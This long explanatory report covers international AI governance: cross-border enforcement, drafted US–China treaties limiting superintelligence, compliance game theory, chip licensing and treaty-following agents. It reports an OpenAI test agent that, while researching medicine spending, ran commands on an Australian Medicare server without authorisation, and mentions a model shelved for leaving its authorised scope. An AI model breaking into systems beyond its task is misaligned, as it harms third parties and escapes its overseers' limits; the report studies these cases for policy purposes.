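Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet, has resisted enforcement of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation. Between 2022 and 2024 the data-protection authorities of France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it a total of about €96 million. Clearview told the Dutch authority that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb said the company was still ignoring European authorities.

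Regulators can still make a service harder to use. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Italians could still download its models and run them on their own computers.

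The Commission also can't always find a European business to hold responsible instead of the foreign developer. Importers and distributors of AI systems have their own duties, but these roles don't exist for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. A European company that builds a product with a foreign model is responsible for the product, but it can't give inspectors access to the developer's laboratory.

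A developer can also leave the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, the maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover equals 15 per cent of a year's European revenue, and the developer would probably rather pay than give up the market. If it earns only 2 per cent there, the same fine equals a year and a half of European revenue, and leaving may be cheaper. The threat therefore depends more on the size of the developer's European market than on the size of the fine, and is weakest against developers that sell little there.

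### One agent in four countries

Suppose a California company trains a model in Texas and runs it on servers in Singapore. A customer in France gives an agent based on the model a research task, and the agent breaks into an Australian government computer. Each of the countries involved has some authority over what happened:

| Step | Who can make rules | Who can judge | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
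| Training in Texas | The United States, Texas and California; the EU, if the company offers the model there | American courts; EU courts, for breaches of the AI Act | American authorities |
| Running in Singapore | Singapore; the United States, for the company | Singaporean and American courts | Singapore, against the servers; the United States, against the company |
| Use in France | The EU and France | French and EU courts | France, against the customer; the EU, against the company's sales and assets in Europe |
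| Break-in in Australia | Australia; also Singapore and the United States, under their own computer-crime laws | Australian courts, and possibly those of the other two | Australia, within its borders; elsewhere it needs another government's help |

The United States has the most power because it controls the company. An American court can order the company to hand over records kept in Singapore, and a federal order to shut down the model would affect users everywhere. Singapore can disconnect the servers, but the company can rent others elsewhere. The EU can shut the model out of a large market. Australia suffered the harm and can bring charges, but it needs American help to search the company's offices. If the French customer told the agent to break in, Australia can't have him extradited, because France does not extradite its own citizens, but France could prosecute him itself.

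A similar breach happened in June 2026, though no customer was involved. OpenAI was running an agent in an internal test and had told it to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

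OpenAI found the breach, which Australia had not detected, in August while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It reported the breach on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for public tip-offs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts that at 84 days after the breach. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare first saw the email almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach after nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Sam Altman about the delay. OpenAI said it needed time to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

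Australia set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. The country's computer-crime laws cover people and companies abroad if the result of their conduct occurs in Australia, so proving intent is a bigger obstacle to a charge than the border. The basic offence of unauthorised access requires that the accused intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Australia cannot prosecute an AI agent, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended it to enter the portal. Under Australian law, a company can be criminally responsible if its culture tolerated such conduct. Prosecutors might argue this about OpenAI, but most of the evidence they would need is in California.

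The Australian government still has some leverage, because OpenAI sells to Australians and announced plans for a Sydney office in 2025. Australia could require companies to follow safety rules to enter its market, as the EU does, and it plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. Such a law could require developers to report a breach promptly to the government concerned. The European and Californian reporting rules would not have ensured that Australia was told, since they require reports to their own officials.

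### Chips, nationality and tasks

A government could base its authority over AI on where the computers are. Large data centres are hard to hide or move, and the host government can inspect them or cut off their power. Keeping track of chips could also help rivals verify an agreement. But a country with few data centres would have no say over models that affect its people, and a developer could rent computers wherever the rules were weakest.

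The United States has partly overcome this by regulating how foreign factories use American technology. In 2020 it began requiring licences for chips that those factories made with that technology for the Chinese company Huawei. It can enforce such rules abroad because the factories need American tools and software, so the method works only while they have no good alternative.

On 12 June 2026, the US government tried a boundary based on nationality, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Bloomberg confirmed with an American official that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, which also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. US export law already treats showing controlled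 technology to a foreign national in the United States much like sending it to that person's home country.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied with the order. Companies usually know where a customer is connecting from, but few online services check passports. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need such checks. Even a precise legal restriction based on nationality can therefore affect many people it doesn't cover.

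The American restrictions also hindered European oversight. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test Mythos, and an EU official said this could happen again. The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, but it can't cancel an American export order, so a developer could be unable to comply with both.

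A body's authority can also depend on its task. In *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (2003), Hooghe and Marks contrast general-purpose governments, such as towns, provinces and countries, with bodies that each handle one problem. A citizen normally belongs to only one general-purpose government at each level, but task-specific bodies can overlap. A farmer might belong to an irrigation district, a school district and a river commission, each with different borders. Governments can also create or abolish task-specific bodies more easily than they can redraw a province.

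An international AI body might have authority only over training runs above a certain size, wherever they take place. Rival governments might accept it more readily than a body with broad powers. But its inspectors would still need a country's permission to enter data centres there, as nuclear inspectors do. The limits of its task would also be hard to define. The Medicare breach, for example, involved AI testing, health data and computer crime, and a body for large training runs would have had no obvious authority over an agent that was using a finished model.

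### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum, task-specific standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's regulator enforced them. It would certify countries rather than individual companies. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

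National regulators would deal with the developers, so a government would not have to admit foreign inspectors to its most secretive laboratories. Trager and colleagues took the idea partly from aviation and the fight against money laundering. The United States already judges foreign aviation regulators in a similar way. In 2021 it downgraded Mexico's aviation authority, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until it restored the rating in 2023. The airlines lost business because of their regulator's failings, which gave them a reason to press their government for improvements.

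A country might hesitate to ban imports from an uncertified trading partner, but under one version of the proposal, it would lose its own certificate if its laws did not require the ban. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, when normally they have to act together to enforce them. Customs officers would find such a ban harder to apply than the Montreal Protocol's, because they can't tell by testing a car whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design its brakes.

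Certifying whole countries would be hardest with the United States and China, where it would matter most. If either fell short, the other countries would have to overlook it or cut off one of the world's largest economies. EU finance ministers spared France and Germany in 2003, when much less was at stake. The proposal also leaves out military AI, because Trager and colleagues expect slower progress there. A government could therefore move a dangerous project into its defence ministry. They suggest starting with a small group of countries, which would make agreement easier but give outsiders less reason to join.

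Downloadable models weaken all of these boundaries. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some requirements, but not if they pose systemic risk. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw such a model from the European market, but it can't recall copies on private computers in Europe, let alone in countries with no AI rules. Users can also remove safeguards from their own copies, and the developer may never find out.

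Certification could still influence a release before it happened, because a government that risked losing its certificate would have a reason to stop a careless developer from publishing the weights. It would do little afterwards, because cutting off trade with the developer's country would punish the release but leave the copies working. Regulators therefore have the most control while the weights are still on the developer's own servers, but the AI Act's exemption for research and testing may apply during that period.

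## A US–China agreement on superintelligence: what exists and what has been drafted

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to hold talks, but had not agreed to limit the AI that either builds. Researchers have drafted treaties that would impose such limits, most of which aim to prevent or delay artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so no limit would last long unless both governments supported it.

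### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

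In September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but China's own statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The term would matter in a treaty because Trump uses it for all AI, while researchers use it for systems that nobody has built yet. A ban on "super intelligence" could therefore cover all existing AI or none of it.

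Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want the two countries to open up their work to each other.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plan for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practices on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel would let each side alert the other directly.

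Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But a government can only report incidents it knows about, and OpenAI took until August to discover that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal in June. The other government also has to answer, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

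Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first rule would cover even a program that schedules lorry repairs, while the second might allow a drone to choose its own target as long as the strike was small. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

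No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a more general statement by Xi, who told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

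A spoken promise can bind a state. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would not make difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that this promise was binding. But Ihlen had written down what he said. In the Shenzhen case, outsiders have only one side's account of what was agreed, and nothing in it suggests that the presidents meant to create a legal duty. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons had no more legal force, but either government could quote it to the other.

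Neither meeting slowed the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen talks, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between these restrictions and the military understanding.

The prospects for a global regulator are worse. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in August 2025, but neither can bind anyone. When the Security Council debated AI that September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over the technology. Trump has since said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. The Security Council could in theory order states to limit AI, but either the United States or China could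 veto it.

### A draft treaty with two vetoes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty.

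Any state could join the agreement. An Executive Council would run it, with the United States and China as the only initial members. The Council would act by consensus, so either member could block any proposal. It would appoint a Director-General to lead a Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Either Council member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

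The other parties would have much less protection. Once the Council's members agreed on an amendment, it would take effect for everyone, even though the remaining states could only make recommendations. France or India would consent once, on joining, and could later be bound by a treaty that the United States and China had rewritten. The draft therefore has almost no power to bind the United States and China, the two most important parties, but strong power to bind the weaker ones.

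This weakness is clearest in the rules on challenge inspections, which are visits to places where someone suspects a secret project. The suspected country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, but only after every Council member had approved the visit. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues model these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it.

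Either country's inspectors could veto a medium-sized training run, because the developer would need written approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If the two governments fell out, training would stop, whereas a deadlock over a challenge inspection would protect the suspect.

The United States and China would also gather their own evidence using satellites and other intelligence, and all parties would promise not to interfere with this monitoring or hide their activities from it. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments. Parties would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Either government could therefore look for a breach without permission, but it would need the other's consent to enter the other's facilities.

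### What the draft would limit

The draft's limits depend on training compute:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would begin at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Some existing models exceed the ban's threshold, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models but could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. The technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

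To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each party would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site, or declare the site where it already was. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those chips. Taiwan could not easily join a treaty that China had signed, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

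Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because such a cluster would need about two years to reach the banned level. They assume that each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The same assumption gives the times for larger clusters, if the chips work together without loss:

| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
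| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Very hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |

The judgements in the last column follow Scher and colleagues. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks, and intelligence services might not find it in time. The cluster would need years to match the largest training runs of 2026. The limit therefore leaves a safety margin for undetected cheating, provided that a run just above it is not yet dangerous, but nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take.

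Better methods would gradually eliminate that margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little more than four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today. A single discovery can lower the requirement faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

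The draft therefore also restricts research. Parties would prevent work on training general models more efficiently, spreading training across many small sites and designing better AI chips, but would allow applied work such as drug discovery. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

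The restriction on research is probably the hardest part to verify, since developing a new algorithm requires no special facility and little electricity. It would also be hard for the United States to promise. Under *Reid v. Covert*, a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, and a ban on publishing research would face a First Amendment challenge. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before an appeals court ruled.

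China's leaders would have less trouble with courts or legislators. The Standing Committee of China's parliament ratifies important treaties, but it does not overrule the Communist Party's leadership. Involuntary defection, in Putnam's sense, caused by a hostile legislature is therefore mainly an American risk. But the Chinese government may fail to stop companies from breaking a ban it has agreed to, as the secret production of CFC-11 in Shandong showed.

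### What would happen after a breach

A state accused of breaking the MIRI draft's rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, much faster than under the World Trade Organization's procedure. If the Council found a breach, it could demand that the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. But a finding requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

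The draft also lets a party act alone, as a last resort, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. That party could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other parties promise not to retaliate. These "Protective Actions" may target any country, including one that never joined the treaty.

The legal basis for such attacks is weak. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not obviously an attack. The parties can promise not to treat a strike on one another as aggression, but they cannot give up the rights of a state that never signed. Scher and colleagues argue that states would carry out such attacks whatever a treaty said, and that writing the rules down may prevent abuse. Their argument would be more convincing if the attacker had to prove its case first,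 but the Council would review an attack only afterwards, and could not condemn the United States or China without that country's consent.

The threat of attack is also much more believable against a small country. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, so each would doubt that the other would do it. The main deterrent between the two is that if one breaks the agreement, the other will stop keeping it.

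A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A state that left in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse, and it could also leave without giving notice. Scher and colleagues call barriers to withdrawal "challenging", and cite North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning.

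### The earlier draft and its majority votes

MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's website includes an earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same compute limits and similar rules on chips and research. It differs mainly in who makes the decisions. Under *Article III*, a new International Superintelligence Agency would employ its own inspectors and answer to a council of fifteen states, none of which would have a veto.

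| | Book draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Approving a challenge inspection | A majority | Every member of the Council |
| Training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Goes ahead if the agency does not reply within 30 days | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
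| Amending the treaty | Any party can block it | Council members decide for everyone |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 12 months |

The book draft is formally stronger. Its council could order an inspection of a site in the United States or China even if that country voted no. It could also change a compute limit by majority vote if members could not reach consensus after trying for 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Smaller states would keep a veto over the treaty's main text.

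The same rules make it less likely that the United States or China would join. Each would have one vote in fifteen on inspections of its most secret laboratories. If both stayed out, the agency could bind only countries that don't lead the field. If they joined and one of them then refused to admit inspectors, a majority vote would not get the inspectors in. The majority's power is also limited because the inspected state would have to approve the members of the inspection team. It could delay a visit by rejecting names, much as the United States stopped the WTO's appeal court by rejecting judges.

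The MIRI draft's smaller council is therefore the more realistic choice, but requiring consensus for inspections weakens it more than necessary. The draft could keep the two-member Council and adopt the chemical weapons rule, so that an inspection would go ahead unless both members agreed to stop it. Each side would have to accept intrusive inspections in return for the right to conduct them. Either could still refuse to admit inspectors, but doing so would openly breach the agreement instead of being a lawful veto.

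### Agreements that end, and institutes that order pauses

Governments may be more willing to sign an agreement that has an end date. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year compute limit, to be signed by China and the members of NATO. During that time, a new organisation would draw up conditions for raising the limit, covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would then have to accept the conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end.

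Under the MIRI draft, the limits last until the United States and China both agree to lift them. Under Finke's draft, they last five years and continue only if the parties agree, so one party could end them by doing nothing. Governments give up less control by joining Finke's agreement, but their partners can rely less on the promise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed a single extension of five years. The two countries used it in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

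A known end date also weakens a pact before that date arrives. In the last round of the repeated game, nobody can punish a breach later, so both parties break the pact. Since they know this in the round before, they have no reason to keep it then either, and so on back to the first round. A high enough chance of renewal prevents this. If the parties expect a renewed pact to last, they will keep the current one in its final round when the chance of renewal is at least (1 − d)/d, which is 25 per cent for a *d* of 0.8 and 67 per cent for a *d* of 0.6. Finke notes that, in practice, developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its final months preparing to race.

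Finke also wants to cut the notice period for withdrawal from the MIRI draft's 12 months to four. He worries that a country outside the agreement could buy enough chips to catch up. The fastest builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months, so members that had to wait a year before responding could fall behind. The shorter period makes joining safer, but it gives partners less warning when a member leaves. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. In his scenario, states would comply mainly to protect their reputations, because they could not shut down each other's chips.

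Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a less drastic treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). It would require audits of any model above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Development could otherwise continue, so governments would give up much less than under a ban.

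The network could bind developers only if each country's law required them to obey a pause. When ten governments and the EU's institutions began building such a network in 2024, its members could share test methods but not give orders to companies, and China did not take part. Each national institute also answers to its own government, so an American institute that ordered an American company to stop while a Chinese rival continued would face the same pressure that led EU finance ministers to spare France and Germany. The proposal would work better if an institute's order took effect automatically and its own government had to act openly to cancel it.

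### When a breach gives a lasting lead

In the repeated game, a victim can always retaliate, but the victim of a broken AI pact might not be able to. If one side secretly trained a system that could speed up its own research or disable the other's defences, the victim might never catch up.

Suppose that breaking the pact gives the cheat a lasting lead with probability *p*. A cheat with a lasting lead gets 5 in every later round. Without one, the victim retaliates and the cheat gets 1 in every later round, as before. Cheating is then worth

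5 + d[5p + (1 − p)]/(1 − d).

Keeping the pact is still worth 3/(1 − d). It is at least as good as cheating when

3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d(1 + 4p),

which simplifies to d(1 − p) ≥ 0.5.

If *p* is zero, the threshold for *d* is 0.5, as before. If *p* is 0.25, *d* must be at least 0.67. Once *p* reaches 0.5, the pact fails however patient the parties are, because *d* would have to be at least 1 and it is always less than 1. The threat of retaliation is too weak when the victim will probably be unable to carry it out.

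Slow detection makes this worse. Suppose a breach stays hidden for *k* rounds and each hidden round gives the cheat a chance *h* of a lasting lead. The chance that the victim can still retaliate is then (1 − h)^k, and the pact holds only if

[d(1 − h)]^k ≥ 0.5.

With monthly rounds, the lowest *d* at which the pact holds is:

| Months to detect a breach | h = 2% | h = 5% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
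| 1 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.96 | 0.99 | Never holds |

If each month of cheating has a 10 per cent chance of winning the race, patient governments would keep the pact when cheating is detected within a month, but not when detection takes a year. Inspectors therefore matter more here than in the basic game, because they also protect the victim's ability to respond.

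Breakout time is how long a cheat needs before it has any chance of a lead. If a country must first spend a year building data centres, *h* is zero during that year, and inspectors who find the project before the year ends can restore the original condition of d^k ≥ 0.5. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran relied on the same idea.

The MIRI draft leaves existing chips running under inspection, so a government that expelled the inspectors could start a banned training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues think a government might need a decade or more to do this if the parties destroyed the chips and the factories that make them. They decided against destruction because it would also end the safe use of AI. Their choice is easier for governments to accept, but it requires a very quick response to an open breach.

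Much also depends on the value of a lasting lead, which is set at 5 a round in the model. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill its makers too. If the winner expected −7 a round instead of 5, the condition would become d(1 + 2p) ≥ 0.5, and a higher chance of "winning" would make the pact easier to keep. A government that shared that belief would need little policing. Trump, by contrast, calls the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA. A pact would be hardest to sustain if one government feared superintelligence and the other expected to benefit from it, because the first could not count on fear to keep the second in the pact.

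The model also treats the two sides as equals, whereas the United States is ahead. Estimates of its lead range from the seven months Finke assumes to the two years Trump has mentioned. If American leaders expect to win an open race, their expected payoff when neither side keeps a pact may be 4 instead of 1. That is more than the 3 they would get from keeping it, so no inspection system would make the pact attractive to them. China would then have to offer something else, or American leaders would have to start fearing the race itself.

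A pact between only the United States and China would not protect them from superintelligence developed elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two countries stopped, the next country would reach their level in about two years. The draft agreement gives other countries a reason to join by restricting trade in AI chips to members, much as the Montreal Protocol did with CFCs.

### Chips that enforce the rules

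Engineers could try to prevent breaches, rather than only deter them, by building a treaty's rules into AI chips. In one version, each chip would need a digital licence that expired every few weeks, and both governments would have to sign the renewal. If either suspected a breach, it could refuse to sign, and the other's chips would stop. In another version, American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently shut the centres down.

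Once a cheating country's licence expired, its computers would stop running and it would gain nothing more from cheating, whereas a trade sanction would hurt the country but leave its computers running. The licence would also expire without a vote, so neither member could use a veto to protect itself.

A simpler method is to connect chips with slow cables. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to run a finished one, so a data centre with slow connections could run models for customers but not easily train a new frontier model. Inspectors can check cables without reading the company's code. The MIRI draft restricts research into better methods of spreading training across distant sites because they would weaken this limit.

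Secure licensing does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could resist tampering by a capable state that feared being caught. Less secure versions might take months. Replacing the chips already in use could take about four more years, though Scher and colleagues think engineers could modify them in one or two if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, governments would rely on on-site inspectors.

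The owner of a chip can also take it apart to break the lock, and a government has better laboratories for this than most thieves. The lock is still useful if inspectors can tell that it has been broken, as they can with a seal on a store of plutonium, because the victim can then respond sooner.

A harder objection is that each side could switch off the other's AI chips for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Hospitals, banks and perhaps armies will depend on these chips, and a government could disable them during a crisis over Taiwan. A hacker might do it too. China is already suspicious of American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, though Nvidia denied building in any way to control its chips remotely. China is also developing its own chips, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered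 few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy.

Some of this risk is avoidable. The licences could cover only large training clusters, so that a refusal would stop the training of new models without cutting off hospitals. The two countries could also put their largest clusters in a third country, which could confiscate them after a breach. Neither measure would help with smaller hidden clusters of older chips that have no locks, so the search for hidden chips would still be needed alongside chip licences.

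### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

Governments increasingly use AI agents, and a secret training project would probably need many of them to write code and run experiments. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi have proposed "treaty-following AI", meaning agents that generally do what their users ask but refuse actions that would violate a chosen treaty. If the treaty banned undeclared training runs, such an agent would refuse an official's instruction to plan one. Two governments could agree to use only such agents for certain work.

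A ruler who needs other people's help to break a promise is easier to trust, as in North and Weingast's account of England after 1688. Officials and engineers sometimes refuse unlawful orders today, but a government that replaced them with perfectly obedient AI agents would lose that check. AI agents that follow treaties could preserve some of it.

Developers can't yet build such agents reliably. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not always stay within its authorised scope, and a treaty is much harder to interpret than the limits of a test. Even the word "periphery" in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty turned out to be open to dispute. An agent asked to approve a "major" military action under the Shenzhen understanding would have no definition of "major" to apply. It might refuse lawful work, or a clever official might persuade it that a breach was allowed. The governments would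 also have to decide whose reading of the treaty the agent should follow when they disagreed.

Even a model that always followed the treaty would reassure a rival only if the rival could check that it was the one in use. A government could show inspectors that model and secretly run another that obeyed the government instead. It could also retrain the treaty-following model to remove its refusals, which would take far less computing power than the original training. To detect this, inspectors would need access to the model's weights and the chips running it, which military laboratories would be the least likely to grant. A treaty-following model therefore adds little protection against a leader who is determined to cheat and has loyal engineers.

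This safeguard could do more against involuntary defection, where an intelligence agency, a contractor or an ambitious company may be secretly breaking an agreement that the president wants to keep. If the violators' AI agents refused to help and reported the request, the president could learn of the breach before the other side did. Governments could adopt the safeguard at home without trusting each other, and it would give them incidents to report through the incident channel. Many agencies would resist it, since an agent that reports violations of one treaty could be made to report other things.
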